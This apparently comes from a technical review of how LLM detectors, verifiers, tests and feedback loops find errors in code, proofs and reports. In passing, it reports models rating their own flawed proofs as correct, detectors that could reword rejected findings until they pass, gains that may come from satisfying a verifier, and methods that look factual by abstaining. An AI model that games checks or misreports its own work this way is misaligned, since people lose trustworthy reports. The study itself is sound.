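Mulakkayala and colleagues compared ways of repairing 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A second model checked each of the 7,926 claims in those answers against the source and marked 3,014 as unsupported. Depending on the method, the system then deleted the unsupported claims, replaced them with text from the source where it could, or tried to rewrite them first.

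| Repair | Claims kept | Answers with unsupported content, according to Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text, otherwise delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, otherwise replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion looks best by the last column alone. Two other judging models ranked the methods in the same order, but all three were poor judges. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, found unsupported content in 78% of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so the percentages are not very reliable.

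The annotators' labels show the harm from deletion more directly. They cover 6,921 of the claims, of which 1,206 are unsupported. The model flagged 1,035 of the unsupported claims but also 1,549 supported ones, a precision of 40%. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore cut the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 4%, but would also remove 27% of the supported ones. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators had marked as clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text.

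In the arrest example, deletion removes the whole sentence, while the rewrite keeps "She could face 15 years in prison." But keeping more text isn't always better. In another case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about its menu. The new sentence was supported but no longer addressed the ambience, and the retention figures still counted it as kept.

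A method can easily reach a low hallucination rate by saying little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a method that gave one-word answers even to requests for biographies, so each of these answers contained at most one hallucinated claim. Refusing to answer has a similar effect. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that several methods reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining and also lost many correct answers.

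Shorter answers can contain nearly as many correct claims, though. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training a model against retrieved evidence cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

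## Tests and tools as the final check

A verifier that only reads code may misread it in the same way the detector did. If the verifier can run the program, it gets a result that doesn't depend on either model's reading of the code. That result is external evidence, like a passage retrieved from a guideline. But a model still chooses what to run and interprets the outcome, and it can get either wrong.

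### Ten reviewers and three test cases

Agarwal's first search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used more than 80 agents and reported a flaw that did not exist. Ten reviewers confirmed the flaw, including a more capable agent that acted as arbiter. A separate instance of the model, which had not seen their discussion, then compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two of the cases would have produced different results from each other if the flaw were real, but they produced the same result.

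The agents had all assumed that a fact about an original message would also hold for altered copies of it. Agarwal blames the failure partly on a habit from reviewing the C++ language standard, where agents could only reason about the text. They kept doing this with software they could have run. Agarwal then required an experiment for every finding. The next OpenSSL campaign found a real vulnerability, but its detectors also had better source material, so testing may not be the reason.

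### Tests that confirm themselves

Tests can go wrong too. In the wolfSSL campaign, a test seemed to confirm that the library leaked a secret value, but the test had detected its own computation of that value.

A test can easily detect something it created itself. For example, a test might search the computer's memory for a secret that a library should have erased. If the test program calculates the secret to know what to look for, the search will find that copy and report a leak even if the library erased everything. Running the test again without calling the library would expose the problem, because it would still report a leak. Agarwal responded with a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour and not its own by-products.

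### When a test finds nothing

A single run that triggers the reported error shows that the error is real, provided the test measures the right thing, but a run that doesn't trigger it rules out only the inputs and settings tried. Agarwal's reviewers, for example, wrongly rejected the lcms2 flaw, believing that triggering it took at least 174 MB of data, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to search the range of possible settings, found a trigger of 4.8 KB.

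The earlier illustrative system shows the effect of this asymmetry. After one verifier check, it has 85.5 true findings and 198 false ones. Suppose a test triggers 60% of the real errors and wrongly confirms 1% of the false findings.

| Illustrative figures | True findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 85.5 | 198 | 30.2% |
| Test triggers the error | 51.3 | 2.0 | 96.3% |
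| Test doesn't trigger the error | 34.2 | 196.0 | 14.9% |

The confirmed findings are nearly all real, but discarding the others would cut final recall from 85.5% to 51.3%. It is safer to report the confirmed findings first and label the rest as unconfirmed. Agarwal similarly flagged well-argued but untested candidates and sent them to the last reviewer. If self-confirming tests wrongly confirmed 10% of the false findings, precision in the confirmed group would drop to 72%.

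A negative test result is stronger evidence against a finding when the finding makes an exact prediction. The OpenSSL finding predicted a difference between particular cases, so the test could create those cases and check for the difference. A finding that some unusual input might crash a program is harder to refute because it doesn't specify which input to test.

A sound test therefore has to specify three things before it runs:

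- **The behaviour it measures.** This means a particular output of the target program, and the value that would confirm the finding.
- **A control that should fail.** In at least one run, such as one on a repaired version of the code, the error can't occur. If the test reports it anyway, the test is at fault. A second control containing a known error shows that the test can detect one at all.
- **A fresh environment.** The test needs a clean build of the released software, without files, settings or data left over from earlier experiments.

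### Exact computation in mathematics

When checking a mathematical solution, a model can hand the calculations to software. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. A model turns the solution into an ordered list of claims. If the problem asks for all solutions, the list includes the claim that none is missing.
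2. A checking agent takes the claims in order. It judges simple steps itself and sends algebra, counting and other exact work to a toolbox, which writes and runs Python code.
3. The agent stops at the first claim that fails, since later steps may depend on it.
4. A model redoes the solution from that point, and the system checks the new version. After the third round, it returns the latest version without another check.

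Checking the claim about missing solutions catches errors that a check of the answer alone would miss. If someone solves $x^2 = 4$ and answers 2, substituting 2 into the equation reveals no problem, and the missing −2 shows up only when the checker asks whether the list of solutions is complete.

Zou and colleagues tested four models on 170 competition problems, for a total of 680 answers. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%, compared with 50.3% for Self-Refine, the best of the other methods. The system corrected 152 of the 393 wrong answers and changed 5 of the 287 right answers to wrong ones.

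The checking agent is a detector in the sense used here, and its performance follows from the published figures. In the first round it objected to 306 of the 393 wrong answers and 20 of the 287 right ones, a recall of 78% at a false positive rate of 7%. (These rates count answers, so an objection to a wrong answer may itself have been mistaken.)

Even so, 176 of the 592 answers that passed a complete check, or 30%, were wrong. One problem was to find all the remainders that a certain expression can leave on division by 32 for positive integers $n$. The agent correctly computed the expression for $n$ from 1 to 50, found the same 11 remainders as the revised answer, and passed that answer without establishing that 50 values were enough. At $n = 51$, the remainder is 28, which was not on the list, and the correct answer has 16 remainders.

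Enumeration settles a question when it covers every case. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle under certain conditions. A program checked all 5,040 orderings and found 56 valid ones, but the solution's answer was 28. A single calculation can also refute a general claim. One solution gave 1,025,156 as an upper bound on an error, and the agent found a case where the error was 2,049,300.

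To see which parts of the system mattered, Zou and colleagues changed one at a time, using an updated version of DeepSeek Flash.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1% | 154,000 |
| Keeps the first list of checks in later rounds | 76.5% | 128,000 |
| No summary of the failure for the correcting model | 75.9% | 193,000 |
| Continues past the first failed claim | 74.1% | 227,000 |
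| No explicit prompt to look for omissions | 72.4% | 198,000 |
| No list of claims before checking | 71.8% | 245,000 |
| No mathematical tools | 67.1% | 55,000 |

Removing the tools lowered the score the most, by 17 problems out of 170. That version also used about a third as many tokens, so some of the drop may come from doing less work. The differences in the second and third rows are one or two problems and could be due to chance.

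Access to Python isn't enough. The rival method ProgCo-Py ran about 40 programs per problem on the original DeepSeek Flash and reached 62.4%, while the stepwise system ran about four and reached 72.4%. ProgCo-Py starts from the proposed answer and checks whether it fits the problem, so it can overlook missing solutions.

The stepwise system overtook Self-Refine only at about 61,000 extra tokens per problem. At 40,000, it was less accurate (54.7% against 59.4%). All the models in the main test ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the gain may be smaller for reasoning models.

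### What a formal proof settles

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a step that doesn't. But a theorem may still be true when the kernel rejects a proof of it, just as a program may still be unsafe when a test fails to trigger a bug.

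Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers and building checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness.

The Lean community used both when it certified the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks on its 17 million lines:

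1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof. They ran on an inert exported copy, so that code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

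*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof could assume its conclusion as an extra axiom.

Only the first check depends on human judgement, and it was unusually easy here because the statement existed before the proof. Often someone has to write the statement specially, and the kernel can't check whether it means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, examines a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI. In about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

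A subtler mismatch arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Their expert committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

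*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five collections of Lean problems for such mismatches. Some come from Lean's own conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without warning. In other cases, the translator wrote assumptions that contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of the "theorem" that establishes nothing about the original problem.

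Checks for these faults also raise false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether formal statements matched the originals, it caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its alarms were right. A two-stage check for arithmetic traps in one collection worked better. A conventional program raised 427 warnings, and a language model cut them to 277 without removing any that people had confirmed as real. On a small labelled set, though, the most accurate filter had 86% recall, so it can discard real faults.

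Developers can also test a formal statement before anyone proves it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements led by Google DeepMind, pairs new definitions with simple facts that should follow from them. Automated provers also try to prove and disprove the statements. If a prover disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, the definition is probably wrong. The project has corrected 291 faulty statements so far, and experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics still review every contribution.

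### Where there is nothing to run

A language standard is a text, so nobody can execute it to see whether a supposed defect is real. In the C++ campaign, Agarwal relied partly on the standards committee's decisions and partly on an indirect test, in which the agents ran 587 small programs through several compilers and looked for disagreements. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but someone still has to read the standard to decide whether the fault lies in a compiler or in the text. The test also can't show whether an apparent defect is intentional. Several agents confirmed one "defect" that was a deliberate choice, documented only in a list of changes between drafts.

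Economic theory is in a similar position, because researchers don't yet routinely write its models in a formal language. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), one LLM proposed results about university grading and a second tried to refute them, while simulations ran alongside. The second LLM's objections overturned three claims, one by counterexample. Koren checked the algebra behind every objection because many were false. The valid ones gave a counterexample or identified a step that didn't follow, while the false ones were often about standard conventions.

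A separate version of the project included a list of every unproved step. The most polished text came from a single model working without outside checks. This evidence comes from one researcher working on one problem, and the draft describes its mathematics as unverified, so it offers a procedure to try rather than a measured error rate.

A program can only partly check a medical report. A short script could catch the earlier mismatch between a 9 mm and a 9 cm cyst, but someone has to look at the scan to find out which figure is right.

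## Feedback and the second search pass

Most of the systems described so far search the material once. When a loop runs the detector again, developers have to choose what to give the second pass. The table shows four options for the hospital report described at the start, which gives inconsistent sides for a kidney stone and contains two compatible sentences about the pelvis that look like a contradiction.

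| The second pass receives | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | The report and the original instructions again |
| The earlier findings | A note that the first pass has already flagged the kidney and the pelvis |
| The verifier's reasons | An explanation that the pelvic cavity and the pelvic bones are separate, so both sentences can be true |
| Rules drawn from past mistakes | An instruction, for every future report, to check that two sentences describe the same structure before calling them contradictory |

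The further down the table, the more the detector can learn, but the more harm a wrong verdict can do.

### Reviewing again with nothing new

In the experiment with 150 planted errors, Song also tested a second review in the same conversation. Song told Claude Opus 4.6 that it might have missed something and asked it to start again, concentrating on parts it had not mentioned. The second reviews scored worse on every measure, with precision falling from 26.2% to 21.0%, recall from 28.3% to 22.7%, and F1 from 27.1% to 21.7%.

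Adding a second list of findings to the first can't lower recall, so these scores almost certainly cover the second list alone. The prompt also gave the model a reason to leave out errors it had already reported. In the first run, a first and a second review together matched 53 of the 150 errors, or 35%. The second list is therefore a poor replacement for the first, but it still adds some errors that the first missed. The F1 gap also depends on the run that Song excluded because of its doubtful origin. Including that run gives the first reviews an F1 of 24.5% and shrinks the gap from 5.4 points to 2.8.

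Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had already tested second reviews of the same texts, with every review in a new session. The second reviewer received the text alone, the text with the first reviewer's questions, or the text with those questions and answers. Another session of the same model answered the questions in place of the writer. Song then pooled the findings from both reviews.

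| Averages per text, with five planted errors in each | Errors found | False positives | Repeated findings | Recall | F1 | F1 if repeats are merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 52.9% | 37.6% | 41% |
| Second review with the text alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 62.0% | 26.3% | 35% |
| Second review with the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 59.1% | 29.3% | 35% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 37% |

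(The last column follows from the averages in the table. All the scores are higher than in Song's later paper because the program that matched findings to planted errors was different.)

In this experiment, a second round produced 62% more false positives in the version with questions and answers, raising them from 5.23 to 8.47 per text. Song's later paper repeats the 62% figure but wrongly adds that recall did not improve, when it rose by almost eight points.

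The extra false positives probably arise because any review by this model produces about five, and pooling two reviews adds most of them together. Song instead attributes them to pressure to report something, which leads a reviewer to invent errors once it has run out of real ones. That doesn't fit the data well. Nearly half of the planted errors were still left to find after the first review, and the second reviewer that received only the text added the most false positives, 4.47 per text, even though it couldn't have known about the first review.

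Few new real errors were found because the model tends to miss the same ones each time. If its misses had been independent from one pass to the next, the second reviewer that saw only the text would have found about 1.2 new errors per text, but it found 0.43.

With questions and answers, the second round found another 0.37 real errors per text and added 3.24 false positives, or almost nine false positives for each real error, compared with two in the first review. But Song's experiment had no verifier. A verifier with the retention and pass-through rates of the earlier illustrative system would cut the second round's ratio from nine to about two, which many users would accept.

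Song recommends using extra computing to run separate reviews in parallel. Keeping only findings that at least two of three single reviews reported gave an F1 of 39.3%, the best result in the study. Part of that advantage comes from requiring agreement, whereas the two-round versions kept everything that either review reported. Applying the same rule to the question-and-answer version gave an F1 of 31.1%, so requiring agreement doesn't explain the whole difference.

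### Giving the detector its earlier findings

In Song's results, F1 rises from 26.3% to 29.3% to 30.3% as the second reviewer receives more information. The difference between the lowest and highest scores is statistically significant, but adding the answers to the questions made no significant difference. However, Song counted repeated findings against precision, and the reviewer that received no information from the first round produced the most repeats. If a program merges the repeats, as OSVerify does before verification, most of the advantage of the extra information disappears. A list of earlier findings may therefore do little more than save the work of merging.

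Information about the first round can also distract the detector. In a pilot test, Song prompted the second reviewer to check the writer's answers as well as the text. In one case, the reviewer criticised the answers instead of the text in three of its four new findings. Song then revised the prompt to tell the reviewer to use the answers only for reference, but false positives fell just from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. Song suggests passing on a structured summary of the earlier findings instead of the conversation.

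These second reviewers knew what another reviewer had asked, but none of them was told which of the first round's findings were correct.

### Giving the detector verdicts and reasons

Agarwal passed verdicts, and the reasons for them, to later detectors. Each new wave of detectors began after one to three candidates had been reviewed. The reviewers did not receive this history. Agarwal stored each candidate's record on disk, partly to keep earlier discussions out of the prompts of agents trying to disprove that candidate.

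The review process removed most of the candidates:

1. The detectors proposed about 171 candidates across the security campaigns.
2. In the first review stage, one agent argued that a candidate was real and two argued that it wasn't. This stage rejected about 63%, leaving about 63 candidates.
3. The second stage used two agents in favour and three against, and rejected about 42% of the rest, leaving about 37.
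4. After practical tests and a review by a model from another family, about 36 candidates remained.

Overall, reviewers rejected about 79% of candidates. The figures for the last two steps don't quite add up, because the outside model alone rejected about five candidates. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages only after the campaigns, and some campaigns had several waves, so the shares are approximate. In the two campaigns that used the final version of the procedure, reviewers rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%.

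These figures measure how much the reviewers removed, not how often the reviewers were right. Nobody counted the real flaws in the software, so recall is unknown. Outside experts did not confirm every finding that survived review. Agarwal lists four vulnerabilities with official identifiers, eight merged fixes and at least one compliance problem, well short of 36.

The campaign also doesn't show what effect the feedback had. Agarwal gives no rejection rates by wave, so we can't tell whether later detectors proposed better candidates than earlier ones. The campaign had no comparison run without feedback, and the procedure, the targets and the operator's experience all changed as it went on. Fifteen agents found two vulnerabilities in the file-system library libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome, which may only mean that Chrome is a harder target.

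### Turning mistakes into rules

Verdicts on individual findings are mostly useful within one project. To make the lessons useful in other projects, Agarwal wrote 56 rules during the OpenSSL campaign. Each rule came from a particular failure or near miss, such as a precondition the agents had overlooked or an agreement that turned out to be wrong. Agarwal recorded the incident with each rule, which lets later users judge whether the rule still applies.

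About 30 of the rules carried over directly to wolfSSL, another cryptographic library written in C with a similar structure. Agarwal believes they improved precision there from the start, but again there was no comparison. It is unknown whether they would help with very different software, and a habit from the C++ campaign had already misled the agents on OpenSSL.

*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which feedback changes the detector's code. An agent writes search queries for Joern, a tool that finds vulnerabilities by analysing a graph of the program. A critic examines the results and opens a ticket for each suspected false positive. If the agent agrees, it tightens the query until the finding no longer appears. The agent also leaves notes for the next generation on which patterns found real flaws and which tended to raise false alarms.

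A query has a practical advantage over an instruction in a prompt because developers can run its old and new versions on the same code and see exactly which findings have disappeared. A language model given a new rule may apply it more widely than intended, and nobody will see the findings it omits.

### A real flaw that reviewers rejected

Every reviewer wrongly rejected the lcms2 flaw, which shows that a loop needs more than additional votes. *CVE-2026-41254 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an integer overflow in the function `CubeSize`, which checks for overflow only after multiplying.

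An overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. A 32-bit number can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If a multiplication should give 4,294,967,300, the program stores 4 instead. A check that runs after the multiplication accepts the 4 because it is small, and the program may then reserve far too little memory for its data.

The reviewers rejected the finding in the fourth round because they thought a trigger needed at least 174 MB. A person then overruled them and had another agent search the possible table dimensions instead of judging the finding. That agent found a 4.8 KB trigger.

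The reviewers had treated the smallest trigger they knew of as the smallest possible one. Another vote on the same question would probably have repeated the mistake, while a search for a counterexample tested the assumption directly. Agarwal proposes automating this search with a "resurrection agent", which would start without the reviewers' discussion and try to confirm any finding they had unanimously rejected. Nobody has tested the idea.

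### How feedback can hide a class of errors

If the wrong rejection had gone back to the detectors as a lesson, such as "do not report overflows that need very large inputs", the next wave might have ignored similar flaws throughout the library, including ones that small inputs could trigger. Feedback can therefore extend the loss from one finding to every finding of the same kind.

The earlier example system shows why this is hard to notice. Its detector finds 90 of 100 real errors, and its verifier wrongly rejects 4.5 of those 90. Suppose that 18 of the 90 are overflows, and that 3 of the wrong rejections concern overflows. Suppose also that the detector learns from these rejections to stop reporting overflows altogether, which removes 400 of its 990 false findings.

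| Illustrative figures | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| True findings reaching the verifier | 90 | 72 |
| True findings kept | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| False findings kept | 198 | 118 |
| Verifier's retention | 95% | 98% |
| Precision | 30.2% | 37.4% |
| Final recall | 85.5% | 70.5% |

Precision improves, and so does the verifier's retention, because the real findings it used to reject no longer reach it. Only recall gets worse, and most teams don't measure it. It would therefore be dangerous to guide a detector with feedback from the web-scanner verifier described earlier, which rejected 13 of 18 real SQL injections.

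Developers can reduce the risk by feeding back narrow reasons instead of general ones. "This value can't exceed 16 because line 40 rejects larger values" is a checkable claim about one place in the code, while "Overflows in this library are usually harmless" covers code that nobody has examined. Developers can also run part of each search without feedback, so that one bad lesson can't affect every detector.

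### Loops that revise the work

When the feedback goes to the model that wrote a proof, a false finding leads to an unnecessary rewrite instead of taking up a reviewer's time. The next check can still catch an error the last one missed.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes one such loop. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it once without feedback. A verifier then checks every step and writes a bug report, and a further review may delete items that aren't real problems. The model revises the solution using the report, and the cycle repeats.

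The verifier checks as much of the solution as it can in each report. If a step's conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete, the verifier notes the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues. After a definite error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. If the model that wrote the solution disagrees with an objection, it doesn't have to accept it, but the prompt encourages it to reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

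The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). When the same models wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best one themselves, they scored between 21% and 38%. The comparison doesn't control for compute, because the developers ran the whole procedure several times per problem, with many calls in each run. They also note that Gemini nearly always used up its reasoning allowance on the first draft, and that the improvement step in effect gives it a second allowance. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra reasoning before the model receives any feedback.

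*DeepSeekMath-V2* searches on a much larger scale. For each hard problem, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then picks the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that reported a problem. The model writes a revised proof from each pair, which gives 512 new proofs per round. If each new proof also receives 64 checks, one round takes almost 33,000 checks. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

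This method also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts graded the final proofs. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it had usually identified the real faults in its proof instead of presenting the proof as correct.

The developers also tested a simpler loop, in which the model revises a single proof up to seven times using its own criticism. Average scores rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. But the verifier that graded the proofs had also supplied the rewards during the model's training, so some of the improvement may come from the model being good at satisfying that verifier.

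### When to stop

A loop needs a rule for ending, and the systems described here use quite different ones.

| System | Accepts the result when | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Winning Gold at IMO 2025* | five checks find no problem | gives up if serious problems persist |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, large search | a proof passes all 64 checks | 16 rounds |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, single proof | the model gives its own proof full marks | 8 attempts |
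| Schmidt, exam questions | the verifier approves the question | one repair |

The simplest rule is to stop when the model reports no more problems. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) examines loops in which a model reviews and repairs the same code until it judges the code free of bugs. The paper identifies a pattern of activity inside the models that represents "buggy code". The pattern appears when a model judges that it has found a bug, whether or not the bug is real, and is absent when the model judges the code sound. The loop can therefore stop before all the real bugs are fixed, or continue through several unnecessary repairs.

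DeepSeek's developers had the same problem. A model asked to write a proof and judge it in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore weighted proof quality at 0.76 in the training reward and self-assessment quality at 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it honestly describes the faults and nothing if it gives itself full marks.

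Requiring several clean checks is safer, but a loop that keeps revising gives a flawed proof many chances to pass. Suppose each check independently has a 30% chance of missing the flaw in a typical bad proof. Such a proof has a 0.24% chance of passing five checks, but the chance that at least one of 50 flawed revisions passes is about 11%. More checks help only against flaws the verifier sometimes detects. With 64 checks, a flaw it misses 95% of the time gets through in about 4% of cases, and one it misses 99% of the time gets through in 53%.

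A fixed limit on repairs makes the amount of work predictable. Schmidt allows one repair for each exam question. About three quarters of the questions the verifier flagged passed after repair, but about one in six of all questions still failed. Schmidt kept the failed questions in the collection with a warning label, which leaves the final decision to a person.

A better rule for a loop that searches for errors is to apply the earlier break-even test after every pass, and continue only if the benefit of the last pass's true findings outweighed the harm from its false alarms. The illustrative second pass meets this test if missing an error is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

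### A complete loop

The following pseudocode combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

```
record = empty list      # every finding, with its verdict and the reason
rules  = rules that passed testing on earlier projects

repeat up to MAX_PASSES times:

    # Search once with feedback and once without it
    found = detector(material, rules, summary of record)
            + detector(material)
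    new = merge_duplicates(found)
    remove from new anything already in record,
        unless it comes with new evidence

    for each finding in new:
        verdict, reason = verifier(material, finding)

        # Route back for rejected findings
        if verdict is REJECT and the finding is serious
                and the reason rests on an untested claim:
            evidence = challenger(try to disprove the reason)
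            if evidence was found:
                verdict = second_verifier(material, finding, evidence)
                if verdict is REJECT:
                    verdict = UNRESOLVED

        add finding, verdict, reason and any evidence to record

    # Stopping rule
    real, false = result of people checking the new findings
                  that the loop has not rejected
    if missed_error_cost * real
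            <= false_alarm_cost * false + cost_of_pass:
        stop

    # Learn only from rules that hide no known error
    for each rule suggested by the record:
        if the detector still finds every known error in a test set:
            add the rule to rules

report confirmed findings first, then unresolved ones
```

The challenger looks for a case that contradicts the reason for rejecting a finding, rather than voting on the finding itself. This is the task that rescued the lcms2 finding. Running the challenger on every rejection would revive many more false findings than true ones. The illustrative verifier rejects 792 false findings and 4.5 true ones. If the challenger revived 2% of the false findings and half of the true ones, it would produce about 16 false alarms and recover 2.25 real errors, or about seven false alarms for each real error. Restricting it to serious findings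 that were rejected for an untested reason should improve that ratio.

The loop should reconsider a rejected finding only if the detector supplies new evidence, meaning a new input, test result or passage of the material, and not just a better argument. Otherwise, the detector could keep rewording the finding until one version got past the verifier. Discarding every previously rejected finding would also be a mistake, because a detector that later found the 4.8 KB trigger could not resubmit its finding.

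The stopping rule works only if people check the new findings, since the verifier's own verdicts aren't enough to tell how many are real. The rule is also based on a single pass. If each pass finds few errors, one bad result may be chance, and a team may prefer to wait for two in a row before stopping.

### Feedback or extra computing?

A second pass with feedback uses more compute than a single pass, and a second pass without feedback would also find something. To show that the feedback itself helps, an experiment has to compare search with and without feedback using the same amount of compute. None of the search-loop studies described above does this with a verifier's verdicts as the feedback.

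Song's comparison of second reviews comes closest. Every version had two reviews, but the versions with questions and answers needed extra calls to generate those questions and answers. The feedback consisted of questions and answers, not verdicts, and most of its benefit came from fewer repeats. Also, the version without information was run only once per text, while the others were run three times.

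In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared results with and without a correction step in a system that answers questions about long documents. A model turns the document into a list of rules and writes small programs that check answers against them. It then drafts an answer. If the programs find at least two violations, the model receives a list of them and makes minimal changes to the draft.

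Kimi K2.5 passed 406 of 1,899 tasks (21.4%) with the correction step and 382 (20.1%) without it. The step ran on about 62% of the tasks, or nearly 1,200, so the net gain was about one task for every 50 corrections. The full system also used about 34,000 tokens per task instead of 22,700. Qi and colleagues did not test another use of the extra tokens, such as a second independent draft.

Part of the gain in their results could be chance. When they switched off the checking programs as well as the correction step, the model passed 10 fewer tasks than with only the correction step off. Running the programs without acting on their output can't change an answer, so that difference must be noise, and a gain of 24 tasks is suggestive at best. The model passed 58 fewer tasks when they removed the list of rules from the prompt for the first draft. If detectors behave the same way, telling them the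 relevant rules before the first search may help more than correcting them afterwards.

Of the revision experiments described earlier, RefineBench most clearly separates the effect of the information in feedback from the effect of extra attempts. However, its feedback came from the grading checklist, so the results show the effect of accurate feedback and may not hold for a verifier that makes mistakes.

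A direct test of feedback would use material with a known set of errors and give every second pass the same number of calls and tokens. One group of detectors would receive nothing new, another the list of earlier findings, and another the verdicts with reasons. A fourth group would receive verdicts and reasons from an unrelated project, to show whether a longer prompt alone changes the results. The same verifier would then check all the new findings, and the researchers would count the additional real errors each group found and the kinds of error it stopped reporting.

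## Setting the threshold and measuring what was missed

When a verifier returns a score, such as the number of votes that call an error serious, developers have to choose the score at which the system acts. The break-even rule derives this threshold from the harm done by missed errors and false alarms. Many teams can't quantify the harm of a missed error but can say what share of real errors they would accept missing. They can use the Neyman–Pearson principle, in which a developer sets an upper limit on how often the more serious kind of mistake occurs and then makes the other kind as rare as possible (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*).

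In a loop that searches for errors, a team might require the verifier to keep at least 95% of true findings, then choose the threshold that meets this requirement with the lowest pass-through rate. Nie and colleagues want to find rare valid proofs among many flawed ones, so they instead limit the share of valid proofs that OSVerify may reject, then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible. Neither limit accounts for errors that the detector never found.

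### How many proofs an expert has to read

Nie and colleagues measure the cost of review as the number of proofs an expert reads for each valid proof that survives the check. If a share $\pi$ of the proofs is flawed, and the system rejects a share $R$ of the flawed proofs and passes a share $s$ of the valid ones, this number is

$$1 + \frac{\pi(1-R)}{(1-\pi)\,s}.$$

The 1 is the valid proof itself, and the fraction is the number of flawed proofs that get through with it. (In the paper's notation, $1-\pi$ is $p$, $R$ is TNR and $1-s$ is FNR.)

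Suppose that 5% of the proofs are valid and the system loses 5% of those. Then $\pi$ and $s$ are both 0.95 and cancel, so an expert would read $1 + (1-R)/0.05$ proofs per valid one. With gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, voting rejected 38.4% of the flawed proofs, which gives 13.3 proofs per valid one. OSVerify rejected 70.4%, which gives 6.9.

| Share of proofs that are valid | Reviews per valid proof, no checking | Voting, $R$ = 38.4% | OSVerify, $R$ = 70.4% |
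|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 65 | 32 |

The saving is large only when valid proofs are rare. In Putnam100, 50 of the 108 proofs are valid, so the lower rows depend on the same rates holding for a very different collection.

For a loop that reports errors, the equivalent number is one divided by precision. After one verifier check, a user of the illustrative system reads 3.3 findings per real error.

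### Choosing the threshold on separate data

A threshold that loses exactly 5% of a sample of labelled examples is about as likely to lose more than 5% of new examples as to stay within that limit. When Tong and colleagues chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets, the true loss was above 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the loss over several parts of the sample, did no better.

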